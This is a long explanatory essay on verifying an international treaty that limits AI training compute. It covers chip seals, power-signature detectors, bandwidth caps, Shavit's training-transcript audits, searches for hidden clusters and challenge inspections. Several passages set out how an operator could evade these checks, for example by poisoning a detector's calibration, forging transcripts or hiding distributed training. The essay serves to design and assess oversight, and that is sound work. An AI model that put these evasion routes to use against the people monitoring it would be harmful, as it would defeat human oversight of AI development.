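A registry shows where chips are, but not what they are computing. Suppose the operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s declares that it only runs a finished chatbot for customers. If a tenth of the chips were secretly training a new model at 40% of their peak speed, they would pass the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. To rule this out, inspectors would secure the hardware, measure the power and data going in and out, and check samples of the computations.

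### Chips, seals and doors

Inspectors would start by comparing the chips in the racks with the registry. They would put tamper-evident seals on the server cases, and install cameras at the entrances to stop anyone from bringing in extra chips or moving declared ones to a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that states could begin such visits immediately, since inspectors need only existing technology and permission to enter.

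Guards at the doors would also have to look for storage devices. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. If inspectors watched only the network, someone could train a prohibited model inside the building and carry it out on such a card.

### Power and network traffic

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, so a chip's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. During inference, power use varies with customers' requests. A sensor outside the chip can detect this difference without reading any of the operator's data. Scher and Thiergart doubted that this would work well against a state trying to disguise its training, and later experiments have partly addressed that doubt.

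In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to one Nvidia H200 and recorded its supply current for 23.4 hours. The detector was fitted only to permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated training with inference, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

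These are good results for a single chip running a tiny model of 168 million parameters, but a cluster would be harder to monitor. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off alarms on many chips at once. But Kimpson did not test this approach, or test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

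The detector is also easy to corrupt while inspectors are calibrating it. Its alarm level is set using a recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms to signal a problem. Inspectors would have to control calibration as tightly as the monitoring itself.

Kimpson describes two other 2026 studies, whose detectors learned from labelled examples of training and inference. The detectors in both studies were at least 97% accurate on ordinary work. Against one disguised form of fine-tuning, detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48 and 88% in the other. Adding a second test in the latter study raised detection to at least 98%.

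Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. In ordinary large-scale training, the groups exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, after every step. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one set of gradients is also 140 gigabytes. Text output requires far less data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that each token sent to a customer carries about 200 bytes of overhead, so a group of chips producing 100,000 tokens a second would send about 20 megabytes a second. If the link between groups were limited to that speed, sending one set of gradients would take almost two hours, and a training run of 100,000 steps would take 22 years.

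Groups of 128 chips, the example Scher and Thiergart give, would keep a large cluster from working as a whole. But 128 H100s could by themselves reach the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold in about seven and a half months, and its lower threshold for post-training in 23 days. Groups of 16 would be much safer, though too small to run the largest models. Developers are also finding ways to train with fewer exchanges between groups, so the limits would have to tighten over time.

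### Sampling the work

Inspectors can use random sampling to check what a cluster is computing, just as they can to check a chip registry. If a share *q* of the chips is doing undeclared work, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If that share is 10%, 44 checks have a 99% chance of catching at least one such chip, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%.

| Share of 10,000 chips doing undeclared work | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Random checks for a 99% chance of detection |
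|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 days | 44 |
| 1% | 9½ months | 459 |
| 0.1% | 8 years | 4,603 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips doing undeclared work and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. But in a cluster of 100,000 chips, 1% of them could reach the threshold in 29 days, so inspectors would need to make 459 checks within that time. They should sample by the hour as well as by the chip, because an operator could use every chip for undeclared work a tenth of the time.

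This assumes that the logs are accurate and that a check of undeclared work will identify it as undeclared. If the operator can record an hour of training as an hour of inference, 44,000 checks are no better than 44. The regime therefore depends on who writes the logs and whether anyone can fake them.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips should keep the log themselves. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The scheme has five steps:

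1. At random moments, roughly every ten days in Shavit's examples, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the copy. The random timing prevents the operator from swapping in innocent weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, containing the settings, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints.
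3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering, and read the hashes. The developer must then produce a transcript that accounts for the weights behind each hash.
4. Inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat only the training between them. If the result is close enough to the second checkpoint, that segment passes.
5. Once they accept the transcript, they calculate the total compute and check whatever else the rules cover, such as the type of data.

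Repeating a sample of segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments of equal size and the developer has faked a tenth of them. Re-running 44 segments chosen at random gives about a 99% chance of including a fake, for 4.4% of the original compute. For a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred H100s could re-run those 44 segments in 13 days.

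Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, with a 90% chance of detecting a run on the scale of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. By the same formula, a stricter limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, applied to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count and treating them as H100s, would require about 1.5 million checks a year and roughly 1,500 inspectors. Even then, inspectors could only count on catching a run that reached twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run would show a model that was still legal.

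The scheme's main unsolved problem is forgery. It adapts proof of learning, a method for proving that a developer trained a model, and researchers have already found ways to fool that method. A treaty violator would be harder to catch than an ordinary forger, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend as much compute on the fake as on the real run. Shavit suggests requiring developers to start from random weights produced by an agreed generator, so that they can't pass off one long run as several short ones. Developers could also submit a hash of their data and settings before training, when they don't yet know what weights the chips will record.

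Developers can't hand over all the data in advance for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of it during training. Shavit left this problem for future research in 2023, and it matters more now that developers routinely train frontier models this way.

The chips are another weak point. Shavit accepts that a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards. He also found no simple way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips until there is one. A treaty with a low limit could not allow many exemptions.

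### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

An auditor who re-runs a computation may not get the same result, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on two computers. For example, a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers that adds 1 to 100,000,000 gets 100,000,000, because it does not keep enough digits to record the difference. If it then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. AI chips add up billions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct computation may therefore fail to match an auditor's copy.

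Inspectors could accept results that nearly match, but an operator could use that leeway to hide messages in a model's output or to run extra work alongside the declared work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) offers a way to remove most of that leeway for inference. If the operator records enough detail about the hardware and software, an auditor can reproduce the output exactly, even on a different model of Nvidia chip. The rounding errors then serve as evidence of which setup produced the output. The method excludes some types of operation and covers only inference, so inspectors would still need to accept near matches for training.

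### Six layers of verification

No single method here is reliable enough to support a treaty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers, each of which should eventually be able to verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | approved software records what the chip runs and signs the record | a rival may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
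| Network taps | separate devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | meters estimate the total work done, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for it | a small violation can hide within the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | employees report violations in confidence and receive protection | success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
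| Interviews | inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | some people lie well |
| National intelligence | agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Versions of the first layer are already on sale. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing the data to each other. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced forms of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential AI safety testing with Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

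The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a violator would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But if a government ran the violation with a small group of loyal staff, whistleblowers and interviews would probably fail together. Baker and colleagues also expect that people could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

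Their proposal also aims to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, but the MIRI draft prohibits smaller runs too. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft's limit. The difference matters for the sensor layer because a cluster of 10,000 H100s does about 10²⁵ FLOP a month, so a 10% error in the meters would be as large as a whole prohibited run.

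### What works now

Much of this regime can begin with inspectors on site, provided that the operator lets them see enough:

| Task | With inspectors on site now | What needs new hardware or research |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips in place | counts, seals and cameras | tamper-resistant chips that report their location |
| Confirm that a cluster is off | disconnect the power and check the meters | nothing |
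| Stop groups of chips from training together | restrict the network links, with minor changes to existing equipment | limits that hold as training needs fewer exchanges |
| Tell training from inference | read the code and logs | power sensors that work across a whole cluster |
| Re-run declared work | repeat it with the operator's data and model | secure sites that keep both secret, and transcripts that nobody can forge |
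| Record past work | keep ordinary logs under observation | secure logging in the chip or in a device beside it |

Published estimates of readiness differ mainly because they assume different levels of access. Scher and Thiergart think verification of many agreements is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. However, they say most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research first. One of the quicker ones is a secure processor that monitors the AI chip beside it, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

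*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more pessimistic about the present. It finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would require major investment. It rates rules on computation in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It also finds that some activities will remain very hard to verify, especially the use of AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices, and that research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

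Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty will cover that work too, so inspectors can't simply read the code. This makes the two estimates compatible. A state willing to show its rival almost everything could accept inspection now, but one that insists on secrecy would have to wait several years. The United States and China are much more likely to insist on secrecy.

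Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two projects that have begun to build parts of the system in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Amodo itself is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. The account comes from companies that sell or develop this technology and gives no detection rates, so the second project will be more informative once the attackers' results are available. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends going further and building a fully verifiable data centre.

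### Which nuclear tools carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that IAEA staff use to judge whether a state is keeping its commitments. Many depend on measuring nuclear material and have no direct equivalent in AI governance. IAEA inspectors can swab a surface and find traces of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, but computing leaves no such trace unless something recorded it at the time.

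Krawec rates the feasibility of three of the more transferable tools. She rates a database of public information as highly feasible. Twice a day, the IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts then check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating, since AI companies already publish reports on their models but could stop at any time. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating.

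Krawec rates an inventory low because no international body exists that could demand one. The MIRI draft would create such a body, and an inventory is the first tool a treaty would need. Her ratings are therefore a better guide to what people can do before a treaty than to what would work under one.

The IAEA's method of combining evidence may be more useful than any single tool. IAEA analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors find and with information from other sources. An AI inspectorate could similarly compare an operator's declaration with its electricity records and public job advertisements. If a cluster supposedly serves a small chatbot but employs dozens of specialists in large-scale training, it would warrant further investigation even if every seal was intact.

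### Assurance and secrecy

Giving inspectors more access also lets them learn more that has nothing to do with the treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of the 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each inspection would have given some assurance of compliance, but also an opportunity to spy.

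Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. If one secret test had been hidden among 50 suspicious tremors in a year, neither number of inspections would have been likely to find it. Three inspections chosen at random would have found it 6% of the time, and seven would have found it 14% of the time. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. A treaty that also banned underground tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

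Negotiators of an AI treaty could make a similar compromise by covering commercial clusters and exempting military ones. Such a treaty would be far easier to sign, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence, because a government could move the prohibited work to an exempt site.

The secrets at risk are also more valuable than those in most arms inspections. The United States and Russia let each other's inspectors check missiles under the START treaties without handing any over, but an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Training code and data could save a rival years of work, and access to a military model could help an enemy find ways to fool it. In a military data centre, a record of power use might reveal when a major operation was under way.

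Daley mainly argues that attempts to solve one of these problems can make another worse. Better analysis of monitoring data would catch more violations, but it would also let a rival infer more about legitimate work. Operators would then want to disclose less, which would leave inspectors less certain. Domestic opponents of the treaty could use that uncertainty to demand more access. Daley makes this argument about an agreement that only requires states to declare and monitor large training runs. A ban would need more assurance, because a missed violation would do more harm.

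### Secure sites and jointly built devices

Most proposed remedies are meant to let inspectors test secret information without seeing it. Shavit suggests a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives inspectors only hashes of its transcript. Later it brings the real data to the trusted cluster, which confirms that the hashes match, reruns the chosen segments and reports whether they pass. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a mutually verified data centre, along with special monitoring hardware in each ordinary data centre.

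Restricting each test's output to pass or fail protects large secrets very well. A thousand such results a day would release at most 365,000 bits a year, or about 46 kilobytes, while the weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up 671 gigabytes. Small secrets are less protected, because dishonestly designed tests could gradually extract the settings for a training run, which might fit into a few kilobytes. Both sides would therefore have to examine the tests beforehand, but a developer that knows the exact tests can prepare a model to pass them.

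China and the United States would also each have reason to suspect chips in the trusted cluster that were designed in the other country. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur can alter a chip at a level too small for ordinary inspection, or replace one piece of silicon inside the package, and a software update can't repair the flaw.

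Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed a device that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. It sits on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world, hashes all the traffic, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can confirm that the device sends nothing else. Both sides contribute to the random numbers the device uses to overwrite parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message. Inspectors can later pick a hash and require the operator to bring the original data to a secure site. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

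The design addresses the export of results more than the training itself. An operator could still train a prohibited model and use it inside the building, although Cankaya and colleagues plan further taps between the chips to detect that. The design also relies on physical guards to stop people carrying data out, and on a separate site to re-run the work. Nobody had built the device when they published the design in June 2026, but they expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in only a few months.

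*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests another way to verify work without a trusted computer. Each side supplies its own hardware, both machines repeat the same declared work, and the two sides compare the results under controlled conditions, so neither has to trust the other's chips. But the inspecting side's machine has to process the operator's secrets, so it must never leave the site or send out anything except the agreed result. The treaty would also need a rule for what happens when the machines disagree, since the cause could be a violation, a fault or an attempt by the inspecting side to manufacture an accusation.

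Two governments could test such rules before either had anything to lose. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to settle how to monitor the limit on underground tests. An AI version could use one small cluster in each country and a model whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek-V3. Each side would try to hide a training run from the other's inspectors, which would test the equipment without either side having to reveal a secret model.

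## Finding clusters that have not been declared

Checks on declared clusters don't protect against clusters that a government leaves off its list. No one has traced the owners of about a million chips, which may be enough for several undeclared clusters. Published research suggests that searchers could find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. Smaller clusters and deliberately concealed large ones are much harder to find. This weakens the strictest proposals most, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could break their limits within a month.

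### What searchers can observe from outside

In arms control, "national technical means" are the ways one state can monitor another without its permission. The most familiar is satellite photography. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections.

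A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so a large cluster needs a large cooling plant, which is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's staff look for this equipment when they map American data centres. They combine satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. They would have less evidence in a country that does not publish its permits.

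An image alone rarely shows what a building is for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other data centres, and think analysts may even confuse them with ordinary industrial buildings. Infrared images help a little, because a data centre stays at nearly the same temperature day and night, while most workplaces cool down when people go home. But a steady temperature shows only that the equipment inside runs continuously.

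Searchers have a better chance of finding a cluster while it is being built. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds that heat and sound would often fail to reveal the cluster once it was running. Building and maintaining it would be much more conspicuous, because few shipyards and cable-laying ships could do the work and ships would probably have to return for repairs. The paper concludes that a hidden site on land is more likely, because it would be far easier to build and maintain. Watching for construction would miss any site finished before monitoring began, so governments have good reason to start archiving satellite images long before they sign a treaty.

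Electricity records offer a separate check. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock, whereas demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls with working hours. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, so the average site could power about 75,000 H100s. The check also depends on utilities handing over their records, and a government hiding a cluster could tell them not to.

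Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help with underground sites, which satellites can't photograph. They have to be close to the target, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country.

### How detection changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten followed these signs down through four sizes of cluster, assuming at first that the owner makes no attempt to hide anything:

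| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | What it could be mistaken for | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | very large cooling plant | other data centres, heavy industry | high |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | other data centres, factories, large campuses | mostly good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | much lower |
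| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | millions of commercial premises | very low from outside |

A cluster of 10,000 chips needs a cooling plant that looks too big for its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a large supermarket. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to attract an analyst's attention. A cluster of 1,000 chips does not stand out in this way, because it uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

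The number of candidate sites also grows as the size threshold falls. One estimate puts the world's data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325, though it probably misses many Chinese and private corporate ones. It also gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Analysts could examine each site above 10 MW individually, but could hardly do so for every site above 0.1 MW. Neither count includes the factories and shops that look similar to data centres.

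The 10 MW dividing line is less certain than it looks in the table. It comes from a single open-source analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested an automated classifier on images of known sites. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. The test therefore does not show whether the classifier can find clusters of roughly 3,000 to 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished capabilities.

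A government determined to hide a cluster can weaken every sign described above to some degree. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They give no probability of detection and say the question needs more study. For nuclear material, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the IAEA's target at about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. The published evidence does not show whether a search for hidden chips would come close to that.

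### How fast a hidden cluster could cross the limits

A cluster's size determines how long it needs to break a treaty. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Dividing a training limit by that figure and by the number of chips gives the time a violator would need:

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) |
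|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9½ months | 8 years | nearly 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

Under the MIRI draft, then, a cluster that looks like a hospital from above could complete a prohibited run in a month. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce, since 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach it and 100,000 would be hard to hide. But that limit would permit a model trained with twice the compute of Grok 4. So far nobody has shown how to set a limit that is both easy to enforce and low enough to stop AI development near its present level.

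The size of the cluster a search could miss determines how low a compute limit it can support. Ten thousand H100s running in secret for a year would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If searchers can't find anything smaller, they can't give much assurance about any limit below roughly 10²⁶. If a government could hide 100,000 chips, that threshold would rise to about 10²⁷.

MIRI reasonably answers that its limit is deliberately low, so crossing it is not the same as building superintelligence. A violator who secretly reached 10²⁴ FLOP would have used about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. This margin gives time to find the cluster, but it shrinks as methods improve. At the threefold yearly rate, 10,000 chips four years from now could do the work of 810,000 today. A hidden project might not keep up with the best methods, especially if the treaty restricted research, but it would keep its chips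 throughout.

Searchers who rely on heat or electricity use may also miss short training runs. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month because it assumes that turning the material into a weapon takes weeks. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a run at the MIRI limit in three days. The signs of operation might be gone before anyone had looked at the images, so searchers would have to find the chips before the run began.

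### Purchase records, intelligence and insiders

Sales of AI chips and the equipment around them leave records. Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so documents from the suppliers of those components could reveal a site that satellites had missed. Customs officers could look for a region that imports more hardware than its declared clusters need. Wasil and colleagues also propose that banks flag unusually large purchases, as they already flag suspected money laundering.

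Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much these records miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is that 660,000 were smuggled to China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the central estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled chips left no public evidence. Treaty inspectors would also see confidential records, but they would be looking for chips that changed hands years earlier.

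The AI Futures Project is more hopeful. Its scenario *Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a deal that lets the United States and China continue to develop AI in data centres that each can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to others. By Epoch's count of 20.2 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000. If those chips were all in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months.

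One of the plan's supplements, quoted in a reader's comment, gives an 80% chance that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With today's stock, even the low end would be 20,000 chips, twice the size at which detection is supposed to become reliable. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about secret projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

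*Plan A* can tolerate a gap of this size because it lets legal projects keep advancing. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would be far behind, and *Plan A* calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A ban removes that protection because no legal projects would be advancing ahead of the violator. The violator would also have fewer new methods to copy, but on balance a treaty like MIRI's needs a better search than *Plan A* does.

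Intelligence agencies would add intercepted messages and human sources. Interception is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Human sources and long surveillance have sometimes worked very well in nuclear cases. In September 2009, the American, British and French governments disclosed a secret enrichment plant near the Iranian city of Qom that their agencies had been watching for years. Agencies also make mistakes, as in 1998, when American officials suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. A team that gained access the following May found empty tunnels.

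A large cluster needs staff, any of whom might report it. Teague and colleagues point out that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours, and many such faults need a technician to fix something by hand. If each person who knows about a secret cluster has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 39% with 50 people and 95% with 300. Small projects are therefore harder to detect through informants as well as by satellite.

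Financial rewards can make whistleblowing more likely. Wasil and colleagues cite the American programme that pays people who report securities fraud between 10 and 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds, which led to a $415 million settlement. But reporting a secret cluster would be more dangerous than reporting fraud in New York, where a banker can hire a lawyer. Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison after revealing details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, and an engineer at a secret Chinese or American cluster could expect treatment at least as harsh. A treaty could promise asylum and rewards abroad. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews in case a government stops its staff from contacting inspectors, though inspectors would first need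 to know whom to interview.

### Training spread over many small sites

A violator might avoid having a large site by using distributed training, in which many small groups of chips, or nodes, train the same model over long-distance connections. Each node keeps a copy of the model, works through its own share of the data, and periodically exchanges model updates with the others.

The less often nodes exchange corrections, the less time they spend waiting. At one gigabit per second, the 140 gigabytes of corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model take 19 minutes to send. A node of sixteen H100s would need about seven seconds for a training step on 100,000 tokens. If the nodes exchanged corrections after every step, they would spend nearly all their time waiting. If they exchanged them after every 500 steps, they would train for 55 minutes between exchanges. Google DeepMind researchers showed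 in 2023 that exchanges this infrequent could work for small language models.

The MIRI draft prohibits this, because it counts chips as one cluster if their owner networks them to work together. The ban is hard to enforce, though, because a node of up to sixteen H100s is legal by itself, and an owner whose node was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how one of the institute's researchers reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well such networks would train models at scales nobody has tried.

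As a result, the draft now also requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. The original rule limited only speed, so an owner could have put more chips in a node by using slower ones. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100s, for example, would have stayed within the speed limit, but sixteen of them reach the memory limit. According to the simulator, the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes.

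MIRI concludes that an undeclared network of tens of thousands of nodes would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The violator would have to withhold a great many chips while everyone else declared theirs, then send technicians to set up and maintain the nodes. One informant could expose the network, and inspecting one node might yield evidence that led to the others.

This is persuasive for a frontier-scale run, but much less so for the smallest run that the draft prohibits. A thousand H100s, grouped into 63 nodes of sixteen, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, or two months if the slow connections halved their efficiency. A few technicians could look after the nodes. When the post appeared in April 2026, MIRI had not yet published the report it summarises, so outsiders could not check the simulator's assumptions.

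### Challenge inspections

Once searchers suspect that a building holds an undeclared cluster, inspectors have to go inside to check. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a declared or undeclared site where one party suspects a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The host has no right to refuse, but it can keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

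In four and a half days, a host could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips, but it could not remove the chips unnoticed, since 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 servers that weigh around 160 tonnes. Inspectors would probably find the hardware even if they arrived too late to catch it in use. If the host claimed that the machines did permitted work, inspectors could leave meters behind. Experiments in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) suggest that these would eventually expose most disguised training runs. Inspectors would need similar access to declared sites. Baker and colleagues recommend comparing each data centre with its building plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms full of chips.

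States have hardly ever used this power. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no party requested a challenge inspection. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection, which it had formally used twice by then. Romania asked for one itself in 1992, after the fall of its communist government. North Korea refused one in 1993 and announced that it would leave the NPT. Inspections that imply no accusation are far more common. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the United States and Russia to each make up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason, and they carried out 328 in all. Those inspections were of declared bases, so they could not have uncovered a secret one.

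Accusing another state is risky. The accuser may reveal how it got its information, and it will look foolish or malicious if inspectors find nothing. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, a proposal published by Uppsala University, June 2026) observes that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. With AI, the main suspects are themselves great powers. The MIRI draft lets the United States and China each inspect suspected sites, or sites they pick at random, without a majority vote, but each would still have to decide whether a suspicion was worth a public quarrel.

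The Uppsala proposal would take that decision away from governments. A new treaty body would run a permanent monitoring network that collected data from power grids, chip exports and cloud computing services, plus any data companies volunteered. Sufficiently abnormal readings would automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to accuse another. States could still request inspections, and the largest declared sites would receive routine ones.

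Automatic triggers should work better for large clusters than for small ones. Suppose a trigger wrongly flags 1% of the sites it covers. The upper estimate for data centres above 10 MW is 1,325, so covering them all would lead to about 13 wasted inspections, which the body could easily handle. Covering a million ordinary commercial buildings would lead to 10,000, more than three times the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out in a year. Random inspections would do no better at that scale. If one hidden cluster sat among 30,000 similar buildings, a hundred random inspections would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

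The data would also have to come from someone other than the suspected government. A government that hid a cluster could falsify its own grid records, and the monitoring network would then detect nothing unusual. Export records from other countries and satellite images are harder for it to tamper with, so they would be more reliable triggers.

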